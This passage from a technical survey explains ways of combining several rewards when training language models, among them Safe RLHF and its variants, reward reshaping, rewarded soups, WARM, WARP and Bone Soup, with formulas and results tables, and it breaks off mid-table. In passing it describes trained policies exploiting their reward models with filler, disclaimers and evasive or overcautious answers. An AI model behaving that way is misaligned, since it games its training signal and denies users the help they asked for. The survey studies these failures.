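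This method and one that only required each reward to reach its target both beat fixed weights. The comparison was fairly careful. The researchers picked the best fixed weights from 10 trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points, and repeated the main experiments with five random seeds. The advantage also held when they trained three times as long, though the fixed weights had been tuned for the shorter run. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its proxy point, did worse than the other two, apparently because training was unstable.

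The study used only one task, two rewards and automatic measures of quality. Its method also needs a trusted measure of quality to locate the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model, but again needed a gold model to find the proxy point.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by using human-written answers as the targets. Their reward is

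−(score of the model's response − score of the human response)²

If the human response scores 3, a response that scores 5 loses 4 points and one that scores 2 loses only 1, so the model is also penalised for scoring too high. In a summarisation task, this penalty was calculated separately for a quality score and for length, and the normalised results were added. This avoided tuning a weight between quality and brevity, though equal weights after normalisation are still a choice. The method assumes that the human answers are good enough to imitate, and it discourages a model from surpassing them.

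### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so a model can meet the limit and still give harmful answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two responses, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

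The cost scale makes the problem worse. Under the cost model's formula, a response with a cost of −5 has a 0.7% chance of being labeled harmful, and one with a cost of −10 has almost none. Lowering a response's cost from −5 to −10 therefore makes it only slightly safer, but reduces the total cost enough to offset a response with a cost of 5, which has a 99.3% chance of being labeled harmful. The multiplier means the weight on harm relative to helpfulness is no longer fixed, but because the limit applies to the average cost, one response's safety can still make up for another's harm at a constant rate. A stricter limit leaves less room for harmful responses but doesn't change that rate.

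Peng and colleagues replaced each negative cost with zero before averaging, so a safe response can't offset a harmful one. The costs in their example became 0 and 5. Their training method penalizes only harmful responses and rewards safe ones only for helpfulness, so, like Llama 2-Chat's threshold, it ignores differences in safety among responses that pass. Its multiplier never falls, though the researchers set a maximum.

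The table compares this method with Safe RLHF on two small models. A response counts as safe if its cost is 0 or less.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Negative costs set to zero | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
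| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Negative costs set to zero | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, both models had an average cost far below zero, yet more than 9% of responses from one and 23% from the other were harmful according to the cost model. The new method reduced these shares to about 4% and 9%. These figures come from the cost model used in training, so they may make both methods look safer than they are. GPT-4, judging responses to a largely different set of prompts, was much stricter but also rated the new method as safer. For Alpaca, it rated 51.16% of responses as safe with Safe RLHF and 72.03% with the new method.

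Other researchers have changed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that meets it with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average.

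### Recent tests of constrained training

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed penalty but charged it only when the average cost exceeded the limit:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

They prove that a large enough λ keeps the best policy's excess cost as small as the developer likes. For example, if rewards lie between −10 and 10, a λ of 100 limits the excess to 0.1. They used a more moderate value in practice. Human judges preferred their model's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

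That result doesn't show that the fixed penalty was responsible, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and harmful labels. They argue that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero just because another response is safer. Six responses to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. However, Dai and colleagues' published training formula includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the labels aren't outnumbered. If all the responses to a prompt are safe, the costs that best fit this formula are all below zero.

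The cost model made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.80, where scores above zero mean harmful, to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. Safe RLHF also limits only the average cost, so safe responses can offset harmful ones.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested adjusting multipliers with GRPO, a newer algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and normalises their rewards within the group. As with Sparrow's rules, the order of normalising and combining the scores mattered. If a developer adds the reward and the costs and then divides by the spread of the total, raising one multiplier changes that spread, which changes the influence of the reward and every other cost. Normalising each score before applying the multipliers avoids this.

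The same multiplier can also have very different strengths depending on whether the scores are added or normalised first. Suppose one of eight responses breaks a rule and has a cost of 1, while the other seven have a cost of 0. The rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and both weights are 0.5. If the scores are added first, the violation counts half as much as a one-standard-deviation drop in reward. If they are normalised first, it counts about three times as much as that drop.

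The researchers tried both orders in a simple simulated world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Normalising first made training more stable and enforced the limits better. Across this task, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, their method met its limits more consistently while maintaining or improving performance.

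Each violation in these experiments counts as 1 and each acceptable result as 0, so the limit is on how often violations happen. An exceptionally safe response therefore can't make up for a harmful one, whereas it can in Safe RLHF. But the limit covers all prompts together, so a model could stay under 1% even if it broke a rule on every prompt about one rare subject.

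## Reshaping each reward before adding it

Safe RLHF changes the weight on harm during training, but at any one step an extra point of safety adds the same amount to the combined reward whether a response is harmless or terrible. Two proposals from Google researchers still add the scores, but first pass each one through a curve that is steep for poor responses and flatter for good ones. Improving a weak quality then raises the total more than improving a strong one by the same amount, so the trade-off rate is no longer constant.

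### Beating a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, started from the goal of training. They wanted the policy to write what the reference model would write if it gave only good responses. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, that could be a stock refusal. The reward follows in four steps:

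1. By Bayes' rule, the target probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability × P(good).
2. Training with a KL penalty leads to a probability proportional to the reference probability × exp(R/β).
3. When β is 1, these match if R = log P(good). A smaller β selects more strongly for good responses, and a larger one less strongly.
4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))), where r_ref is the score of the reference response.

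The reward is therefore

R = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

The slope of the log-sigmoid transformation at any score equals the probability that a judge would prefer the reference response. The transformed reward therefore rises by about 0.95 per point when a response scores 3 points below the reference, 0.5 per point when the scores are equal, and 0.05 per point when it scores 3 points above.

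Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

### Why "and" becomes a sum

With several reward models, the goal is a response that is good on every count. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is a product:

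P(all good) = P(good on 1) × P(good on 2) × … × P(good on k)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as with Sparrow's ranking formula, so the reward is the sum of the transformed scores. However, Sparrow's formula compared every response with the same average preference score.

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response to a single prompt. Helpful responses can still be more harmful in general, but for any given response, a judge's verdict on helpfulness must carry no information about their verdict on harmlessness. This can fail when a request is ambiguous. Suppose half of all judges think a question about picking locks comes from someone locked out, and consider a full answer both helpful and harmless. The other half suspect a burglar and consider it neither. The probability that a judge finds the answer both helpful and harmless is 0.5, but multiplying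 the separate probabilities gives 0.25. Two reward models that measure nearly the same quality cause a similar error, because the product penalises one flaw twice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't reveal how the judgements interact, so some assumption is unavoidable.

### Breaking a tie

In the example at the start, response A scored 4 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, response B scored 1 and 0, and a plain sum gave both a total of 1. Suppose the reference response scores 0 on both. The transformed rewards are:

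- A: log(0.982) + log(0.047) ≈ −0.02 − 3.05 = −3.07
- B: log(0.731) + log(0.5) ≈ −0.31 − 0.69 = −1.01

B now leads by 2.06, so with β = 1, training multiplies its odds against A by about 7.8. A small gain in harmlessness is worth about 53 times as much as the same gain in helpfulness for A, but only about 1.9 times as much for B. Extra helpfulness alone could never bring A level with B, because a transformed score never rises above zero and A has already lost 3.05 on harmlessness.

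The result depends on the reference scores. If they were 3 for helpfulness and −6 for harmlessness, A would pass both comparisons more often than not, while B would usually fail on helpfulness. Training would then multiply the odds of A against B by about 5.9. Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights and use the references to set the balance. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its reward level off at a lower score, which shifts training towards the others. A developer still has to choose how the qualities trade off, but does so by setting a reference score for each one instead of a weight.

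### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights between 0.1 and 0.9 and reporting the best. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, according to a larger reward model not used in training.

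The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 responses. This held even when the policy had barely moved from the starting model and had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models. The researchers credit this part of the gain to the "and" effect. Further from the starting model, the policies trained on raw scores got worse, and the gap grew. The transformed sum also produced responses whose two scores were closer together. The definition of a win somewhat favours this method, since it requires success on both counts, which the transformation is designed to reward.

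In tests with one reward at a time, training on raw helpfulness scores led the policy to write more lists, and training on raw harmlessness scores led it to recommend doctors, lawyers or therapists more often. Transforming the scores reduced both effects.

A later test, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on a single reward and had another model compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% for the policy trained on raw scores and 47.6% for the one trained on log-sigmoid scores, so the transformation prevented a collapse but didn't improve on the starting model. Using the probability of beating the reference as the reward, without the logarithm, gave 70.8%. That reward can't fall below zero, whereas the log-sigmoid has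 no lower limit.

Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 gave 67.0%, although this transformation is linear. Shrinking the rewards works much like strengthening the KL penalty, so some of the benefit of reshaping in this test may come from weaker optimisation. This explanation applies less to Wang and colleagues' results, because they compared policies at equal KL divergence.

### Diminishing returns above a threshold

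*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases its curve on the Inada conditions from economics, which describe how satisfaction depends on the amount of a good, such as bread. More bread is always better, but each piece adds less than the one before. An extra piece adds almost nothing for someone with an endless supply and an enormous amount for someone who is starving.

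Their Inada reward transformation applies a different formula on each side of a threshold τ:

- If r is above τ, the new score is ((r − τ + 1)^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ is 1.
- If r is at or below τ, the new score is b × (r − τ).

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. The factor b multiplies the penalty for each point below τ, so b = 2 doubles that penalty. The parameter γ controls how quickly gains above τ lose value. They count in full at γ = 0, while at γ = 1 the first point above τ adds 0.69 and the tenth adds about 0.10.

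The formula follows the Inada conditions only loosely. Below the threshold it is a straight line, so a fall from −10 to −11 lowers the reshaped reward by the same amount as a fall from −1 to −2. The log-sigmoid curve is also nearly straight far below its reference. With either method, if two qualities are both very poor, a gain in one offsets a loss in the other at an almost constant rate.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues' main experiment reshaped only harmlessness, with τ at 0, b at 2 and γ at 1. With these settings, response A gets 4 + 2 × (−3) = −2 and response B gets 1 + 0 = 1, so this method also breaks the tie in B's favour. But the helpfulness score has no ceiling, so A would match B's total if its helpfulness rose from 4 to 7.

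### The Gemma test

The policy and both reward models were versions of Gemma 2B. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the resulting policy with one trained on a plain sum of the rewards. Excluding ties, the policy trained on reshaped rewards won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, 55% of all comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of the total and lost about 11%. On helpfulness, 19% were ties, so it won about 42% and lost about 39%.

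The plain-sum policy was a weak baseline because it had learned to exploit both rewards. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries, a smiley face and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor.

The table shows the results for other settings, always with τ at 0. Win rates leave out ties.

| Penalty factor b | γ | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
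|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 59% | 50% | 63% | 16% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 31% | 61% | 8% |

Removing the extra penalty for shortfalls (b = 1) produced a policy that dodged questions, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. Removing the diminishing returns (γ = 0) had a much smaller effect, lowering the harmlessness win rate by ten points and raising the helpfulness win rate by eight. If ties count as half a win, the version without diminishing returns did slightly better on average across the two qualities, so the experiment provides little evidence that diminishing returns help.

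Some of the results are hard to explain. With b and γ both at 1, an extra point of harmlessness never adds more to the combined reward than it would in a plain sum, yet the policy became more evasive. Tripling the penalty for shortfalls, with no diminishing returns, made the policy lose three-quarters of the decided harmlessness comparisons.

Chance may be part of the reason. When b is 1 and γ is 0, changing τ only adds a constant to every score, which doesn't change the ideal policy. Yet on the validation data, win rates for the four values of τ ranged from 48% to 68% on harmlessness and from 50% to 65% on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the best of 24 settings as their main one. They then tested it on new prompts, which guards against a lucky choice of prompts but not against a lucky training run. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and that larger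 models might behave differently.

### Scores that shift from prompt to prompt

Reshaping also creates a problem that a plain sum avoids. Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, as Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note in *HelpSteer2*. In a plain sum, this offset cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt. With a fixed threshold, the offset still matters because it affects which side of the threshold a response falls on.

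Suppose the harmlessness model adds 5 to every score for some prompt, so A scores 2 and B scores 5. Their helpfulness scores remain 4 and 1. The table shows A's lead over B under each method, where a negative number means B is ahead.

| Method | Original scores | Harmlessness scores raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference fixed at 0 | −2.06 | 0.17 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference response scored on the same prompt | −2.06 | −2.06 |
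| Inada transformation of harmlessness, τ fixed at 0 | −3 | 2.31 |

Both methods with a fixed standard now prefer A, although the responses haven't changed. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the offset, because both scores contain it. In Wang and colleagues' ablation on helpfulness, using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 gave worse results than using raw scores, while subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues nevertheless use one threshold for all prompts, which they consider more principled and scalable than a reference that depends on the prompt. Their case would be stronger for a reward model whose zero has a fixed meaning, such as Safe RLHF's cost model.

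Real reward models' scores shift between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models on HelpSteer2 prompts and found that 34% to 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts, compared with almost none for human ratings. Three of the six were trained on ratings, so Bradley-Terry training can't be the only cause. For five of the models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses from the original HelpSteer dataset kept 46% to 60% of those from HelpSteer2.

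Measuring each response against others to the same prompt also has a drawback, because some prompts really do get worse responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score before selecting the best responses across many prompts, the selected responses were less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues' method could have a similar weakness. In their combined experiments, the harmlessness reference was the median score of the starting model's responses. If all of those responses to a prompt are harmful, half of them still score above the reference. A stock refusal is a firmer reference for harmlessness, but it can't be used to judge helpfulness.

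In 2026, Fan and colleagues still describe a plain or weighted sum as the default for checklists. They too set their limits separately for each prompt. They estimate typical low and high scores from the current group of responses and clip each criterion's scores to that range, so adding a constant to all of a criterion's scores shifts the limits as well.

### No interaction before the sum

Both transformations still treat the scores as independent, because each curve takes only its own score as input. The log-sigmoid sum rewards being good on every count, but it can't make one quality matter only when another is present. That requires a conditioned reward or some other link between the scores before they are added.

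Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build such links into checklists. For example, a response earns less credit for using evidence if its facts are probably wrong. When one criterion depends strongly on another, it keeps only 20% of its credit if the other is not met, and partial credit if the judge is unsure. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, this raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 for a weighted sum to 72.6. Withholding the credit entirely gave 64.0. Lv and colleagues argue that strict conditions are brittle because one wrong verdict from the judge can cancel credit that a response deserves.

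## Rewarded soups: averaging the parameters of separately trained models

A developer who weights or reshapes rewards has to choose the balance between them before training. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed postponing that choice by training networks on separate rewards and then averaging their parameters, a technique called parameter interpolation. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier technique that averages networks trained for the same goal with different settings. The language models in the experiments are long outdated, but researchers still build on the method and use it as a baseline.

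### Choosing the balance after training

The method has four steps:

1. Make one copy of a pre-trained model for each reward.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward only.
3. Average the copies, parameter by parameter, with coefficients that add up to 1.
4. Try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the set that suits the user best.

With two networks, the averaged parameters are

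θ = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two networks and c₁ and c₂ the coefficients. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness network and 0.10 in the harmlessness network, coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 make it 0.25. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the originals.

This can save a lot of training. With three rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible weighted sums. Offering all of them would take 66 training runs, while a rewarded soup needs three. Many of the 66 runs might also be redundant. In a simulated treasure hunt that traded treasure value against travel time, *SURF* (2026) found that evenly spaced reward weights often led to nearly identical policies.

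The coefficients only set how close the final network's parameters are to those of each original network, whereas reward weights set how much a point of reward counts during training. A network's output is not proportional to its parameters, so a network halfway between two good ones could, in principle, produce nonsense.

### Two working hypotheses

Ramé and colleagues therefore stated two assumptions, which they called working hypotheses because they had evidence for them but no general proof.

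One requirement is linear mode connectivity, which means that the averaged network scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the original networks' scores, using the same coefficients. If one network averages 4 on helpfulness and the other 1, the network halfway between them should score at least 2.5. This is a modest requirement, because a developer could get 2.5 without averaging any parameters, by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which network answers it.

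The other hypothesis, a much stronger claim, is that the averaged networks trace the Pareto front. Nobody can check this directly because the true front is unknown, so Ramé and colleagues compared the averaged networks with networks trained on weighted sums of the same rewards, keeping everything else fixed.

Both hypotheses depend on the networks starting from the same pre-trained model. Two networks can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them would mix units that do unrelated things. Fine-tuning usually changes a pre-trained network only slightly, so the copies keep the same arrangement. For such small changes, the change in a network's output is almost proportional to the change in its parameters, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions. The error in this approximation grows with the square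 of the distance between the networks. In an image-captioning test, averaging the predictions worked better but required running both networks, as do methods that combine models' predictions during decoding.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random parameters. This may explain a failure in *LEMUR* (2026), which trained two controllers for a simulated running robot from the same initial parameters. One controller's reward weighted two objectives at 0.6 and 0.4, and the other's reversed the weights. Although the two goals were quite similar, no average of the controllers gave an adequate compromise. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues had more success with a simulated humanoid, which they first trained to run and then fine-tuned on two different rewards.

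### Equal coefficients are not equal weights

A network with a single parameter t shows how coefficients and reward weights differ. Suppose the two rewards are

R₁ = −4(t − 1)² and R₂ = −(t + 1)²

Training on R₁ alone gives t = 1, and training on R₂ alone gives t = −1. With equal reward weights, the best value is where the slope of R₁ + R₂ is zero:

−8(t − 1) − 2(t + 1) = 0, so t = 0.6

Averaging the two networks equally gives t = 0. The best point, t = 0.6, is on the line between them, but reaching it requires a coefficient of 0.8 on the first network, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

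| Coefficient on the first network | t | R₁ | R₂ | Average of R₁ and R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.64 | −2.56 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −16 | 0 | −8 |

For a user who values the rewards equally, the equal average is worse than the first network alone. Both hypotheses still hold, because at t = 0 each reward is higher than the average of its values at the two ends, and every value of t from −1 to 1 is on the Pareto front. The equal average is the best choice for a user who gives R₁ a weight of 0.2 and R₂ a weight of 0.8.

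The mismatch arises because R₁ falls four times as steeply as R₂ when t moves away from its best value. Ramé and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this simple shape, the right coefficient is proportional to the reward weight multiplied by the steepness, or curvature, of the reward. Here that gives

c₁ = (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8

Rescaling a reward also affects the two methods differently. Doubling R₁ moves the optimum of the equally weighted sum from 0.6 to about 0.78, but it leaves the first network at t = 1, so the equal average of the parameters stays at 0. (With a KL penalty, doubling a reward would also change the network trained on it.) Parameter averaging therefore avoids some of the problems that reward scale causes for weighted sums, but a user can't tell from its coefficients what trade-off they produce.

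In a captioning test where the two rewards measured overlap with human captions, setting the averaging coefficients equal to the user's reward weights was close to optimal. Choosing the coefficients by trying different values on separate examples also worked, and doesn't require the curvatures to be similar.

### When the best network is off the line

With more than one parameter, the right coefficient can differ from one parameter to the next. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

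r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The separately trained networks are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). With equal reward weights, the optimum is (2, −0.6). A rewarded soup can't reach this point because it uses the same coefficient for both parameters, and the first network would need a coefficient of 0.5 for x but 0.2 for y.

Xie and colleagues compare this optimum, which has an average reward of −2.6, with the equal average, (2, 0), which has −3.5. Most of that gap comes from a poor choice of coefficient, since a weight of about 0.29 on the first network raises the average reward to −2.86. The remaining 0.26 is lost because averaging can only reach points on the line between the two networks.

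Ramé and colleagues prove a limit on this cost for rewards of the same general shape. It depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any one parameter. Suppose each network scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the user weights them equally. The best averaged network then falls short of the optimum by at most

¼ × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

The shortfall is zero if the curvatures are equal, at most about 0.03 if they differ by a factor of 2, and at most about 0.17 if they differ by a factor of 10. Real rewards have this shape only approximately, and only near the trained networks.

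### Results with LLaMA-7B

For the main language experiments, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, to follow instructions. They then trained it with PPO to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. One reward model scored the summaries for completeness and the other for factual accuracy.

In all these tasks, the averaged networks did better than the straight line between the two originals, as the first hypothesis predicts. Their front also passed through the result of training on an equally weighted sum. For the two summarisation tasks, the researchers trained networks with several reward weights and measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, with a smaller area being better.

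| Task | Averaged parameters | Weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Weighting the rewards did better on news, where averaging left an area about 8% larger. Averaging did better on Reddit posts, but by less than 1%. The results support averaging as a way to approximate the true front with little compute, but they don't show that it reaches that front.

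The summaries themselves changed gradually. For an article about mobs in Malawi killing people they suspected of being vampires, the network trained for completeness produced a summary that included the killings and the no-go zones that the United Nations and the US embassy declared. The one trained for factual accuracy produced only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." Most of the averaged networks kept some of the detail, and all the summaries remained grammatical. Doubling the length of training on news summaries, which could have moved the networks' parameters further apart, didn't make averaging fail.

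Ramé and colleagues also averaged the parameters of four assistant networks with equal weights, each network trained on a different reward model, and found that the result balanced the four rewards well. But all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. The test therefore shows that averaging can work with four networks, but doesn't establish that it can reconcile four conflicting values. None of the LLaMA experiments set a helpfulness reward against a harmlessness reward.

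### Similar rewards and conflicting ones

The image experiments did include conflicting rewards. Training a captioning network on METEOR, the measure of matching wording that Moskovitz and colleagues also used, made its captions worse on the other measures. When METEOR was one of the two rewards, training on weighted sums of the rewards gave better results than averaging parameters.

Results were similar for an image generator. With two reward models for visual appeal, averaging the networks' parameters beat training one network on a weighted sum of the rewards. Mixing in a little of the second network even raised the first network's score on the reward it was trained on. Ramé and colleagues then added a reward for images that a detector considered safe. This reward conflicted with the other two because the detector flagged low-quality images less often. Training on a weighted sum of all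 three rewards did better than averaging three networks. Training on a weighted sum also did slightly better for the simulated humanoid, where one reward measured only speed and the other also penalised forceful movements.

The researchers conclude that averaging works best when the rewards are similar. They suggest two reasons. Conflicting rewards push the networks further apart, so the path between them may pass through networks that perform poorly. Such rewards are also likely to differ more in curvature, which allows a larger shortfall even if the path is smooth. This limitation matters because users have the most reason to adjust the balance when the rewards conflict.

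Combining the two methods can help. In the captioning test, Ramé and colleagues improved the front by adding a network trained on an equally weighted sum as an intermediate point, so each average covered a shorter distance. For strongly conflicting rewards, they propose first training one network on the weighted sum, then making a specialised copy for each reward and averaging the copies.

### Which users the guarantee covers

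Ramé and colleagues prove that if the averaged networks trace the Pareto front, one of them is optimal for any user who values outputs by a weighted sum of the rewards. They acknowledge that such a sum "cannot encapsulate all types of (human) preferences".

The best network for such a user must be on the Pareto front, since any network that did better on one reward and no worse on the others would suit the user at least as well. If the averaged networks cover the front, one of them must have the same scores as this best network. The argument would also work for a user with diminishing returns, provided the user cares only about each reward's average over all responses. It fails for a user who cares how qualities combine within each response.

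Suppose half of one model's responses are both helpful and harmless, and the other half are neither. Half of a second model's responses are only helpful, and the other half are only harmless. Both models average 50% on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness. A user who values only responses that are both helpful and harmless gets them half the time from the first model and never from the second. Because the two models have the same average scores, this user isn't guaranteed the better one when choosing from a front drawn from those averages.

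Ramé and colleagues tested some captioning measures that weren't weighted sums of the training rewards, and averaging the parameters gave better results than either original network. This is encouraging, but all the measures compared captions with the same human-written references, so they were more closely related than helpfulness and harmlessness often are.

### Averaging out noise: WARM and WARP

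Two later methods from Google DeepMind instead average the parameters of networks trained for the same goal, which reduces the errors of individual training runs but doesn't balance different values.

WARM averages the parameters of several reward models trained on the same comparisons of summaries, but with different data orders and settings such as the learning rate. An AI judge preferred a policy trained with the averaged reward model over one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging the models' scores did.

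*WARM* explains this with a simplified two-layer network. If each training run learns to use a feature of the text with probability p, averaging many models' scores gives that feature a strength proportional to p. Averaging their parameters gives it a strength proportional to p², because the feature has to survive in both layers. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a strength of 0.81, while one that 20% learn keeps only 0.04. This is useful if the rare features are mistakes, but in a rewarded soup a behaviour may be rare because only one of the rewards reinforces it. If the same effect applies there, averaging could weaken a caution that only the harmlessness network has learned.

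WARP averages policies. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, trained copies of Gemma 7B on the same reward but with the prompts in different orders. They then merged the copies in three stages:

1. During training, the KL penalty compares each policy with a moving average of its own recent parameters, so the reference model gradually changes.
2. After training, a curved form of averaging merges the policies.
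3. The merged policy moves part of the way back towards the starting model, which lowers its reward but reduces its KL divergence by proportionally more.

Ordinary averaging shrinks the changes that training made to the two policies, and the curved average corrects this. The changes were nearly at right angles. If two such changes have the same length, their ordinary average is only about 71% as long (1 divided by the square root of 2), so the merged policy is closer to the starting point than either trained policy. The curved average multiplies each change by about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the full length. In the experiments it produced higher rewards than ordinary averaging, with slightly higher KL divergence.

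The same geometry suggests how rewarded soups could become diluted. If four networks' parameter changes are equally long and at right angles to one another, averaging the networks equally keeps only a quarter of each change, and the result is half as far from the starting point as each network is.

The researchers repeated the three stages, starting each new round from a model 30% of the way from the previous starting point to the merged policy. After three rounds, the model scored 66.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 55.6% for Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1. In direct comparisons with Mixtral, another company's model, its preference score was 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the Gemma release. Further rounds brought no improvement. These gains show that averaging works well in Gemma when the networks share a goal, which is the easiest case for linear mode connectivity.

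### Bone Soup: mixing the rewards before averaging

Xie and colleagues' method for conflicting rewards, Bone Soup, trains each network on a weighted sum in which one reward dominates. For two rewards, the weights might be 0.7 and 0.3 for one network and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other. Each network learns something about both goals, and their parameters stay closer together than if each had trained on a single reward.

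The coefficients then have to account for the mixed training. A user who wants reward weights of 0.6 and 0.4 needs a coefficient c on the first network such that

0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.6

which gives c = 0.75. A user who cares only about the first reward would need 1.75 and −0.75, which takes the parameters beyond the first network instead of between the two. Training on mixed rewards therefore makes balanced preferences easier to serve and extreme ones harder.

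In the two-parameter example, networks trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 average to about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum. In tests on Llama 2 7B, Xie and colleagues scored each front by the area it covered, with higher scores being better. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup scored 1.24, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups. For helpfulness and humour, it scored 1.24, compared with 1.12. Part of the gain may have come from an extra step, in which Xie and colleagues moved the averaged network further from its starting point by an amount they tuned on validation data.

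They also used the relevance, accuracy and completeness rewards from Fine-Grained RLHF, again with T5-large. When they combined all three rewards, training on weighted sums produced a better front than rewarded soups, and Bone Soup produced a better one than either. All these results come from automatic judges.

### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add differences between networks instead of averaging the networks themselves. For each quality, they train one network on people's preferences and another on the same comparisons with the labels reversed. Subtracting the second network's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, and the final model is

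θ = θ_base + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

A user can change a and b without retraining, even to negative values. When both are 1, each vector keeps its full size, so adding another quality doesn't automatically dilute the others.

Liang and colleagues compared the method with a rewarded soup on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored the answers. The refusals are to harmless factual questions.

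| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
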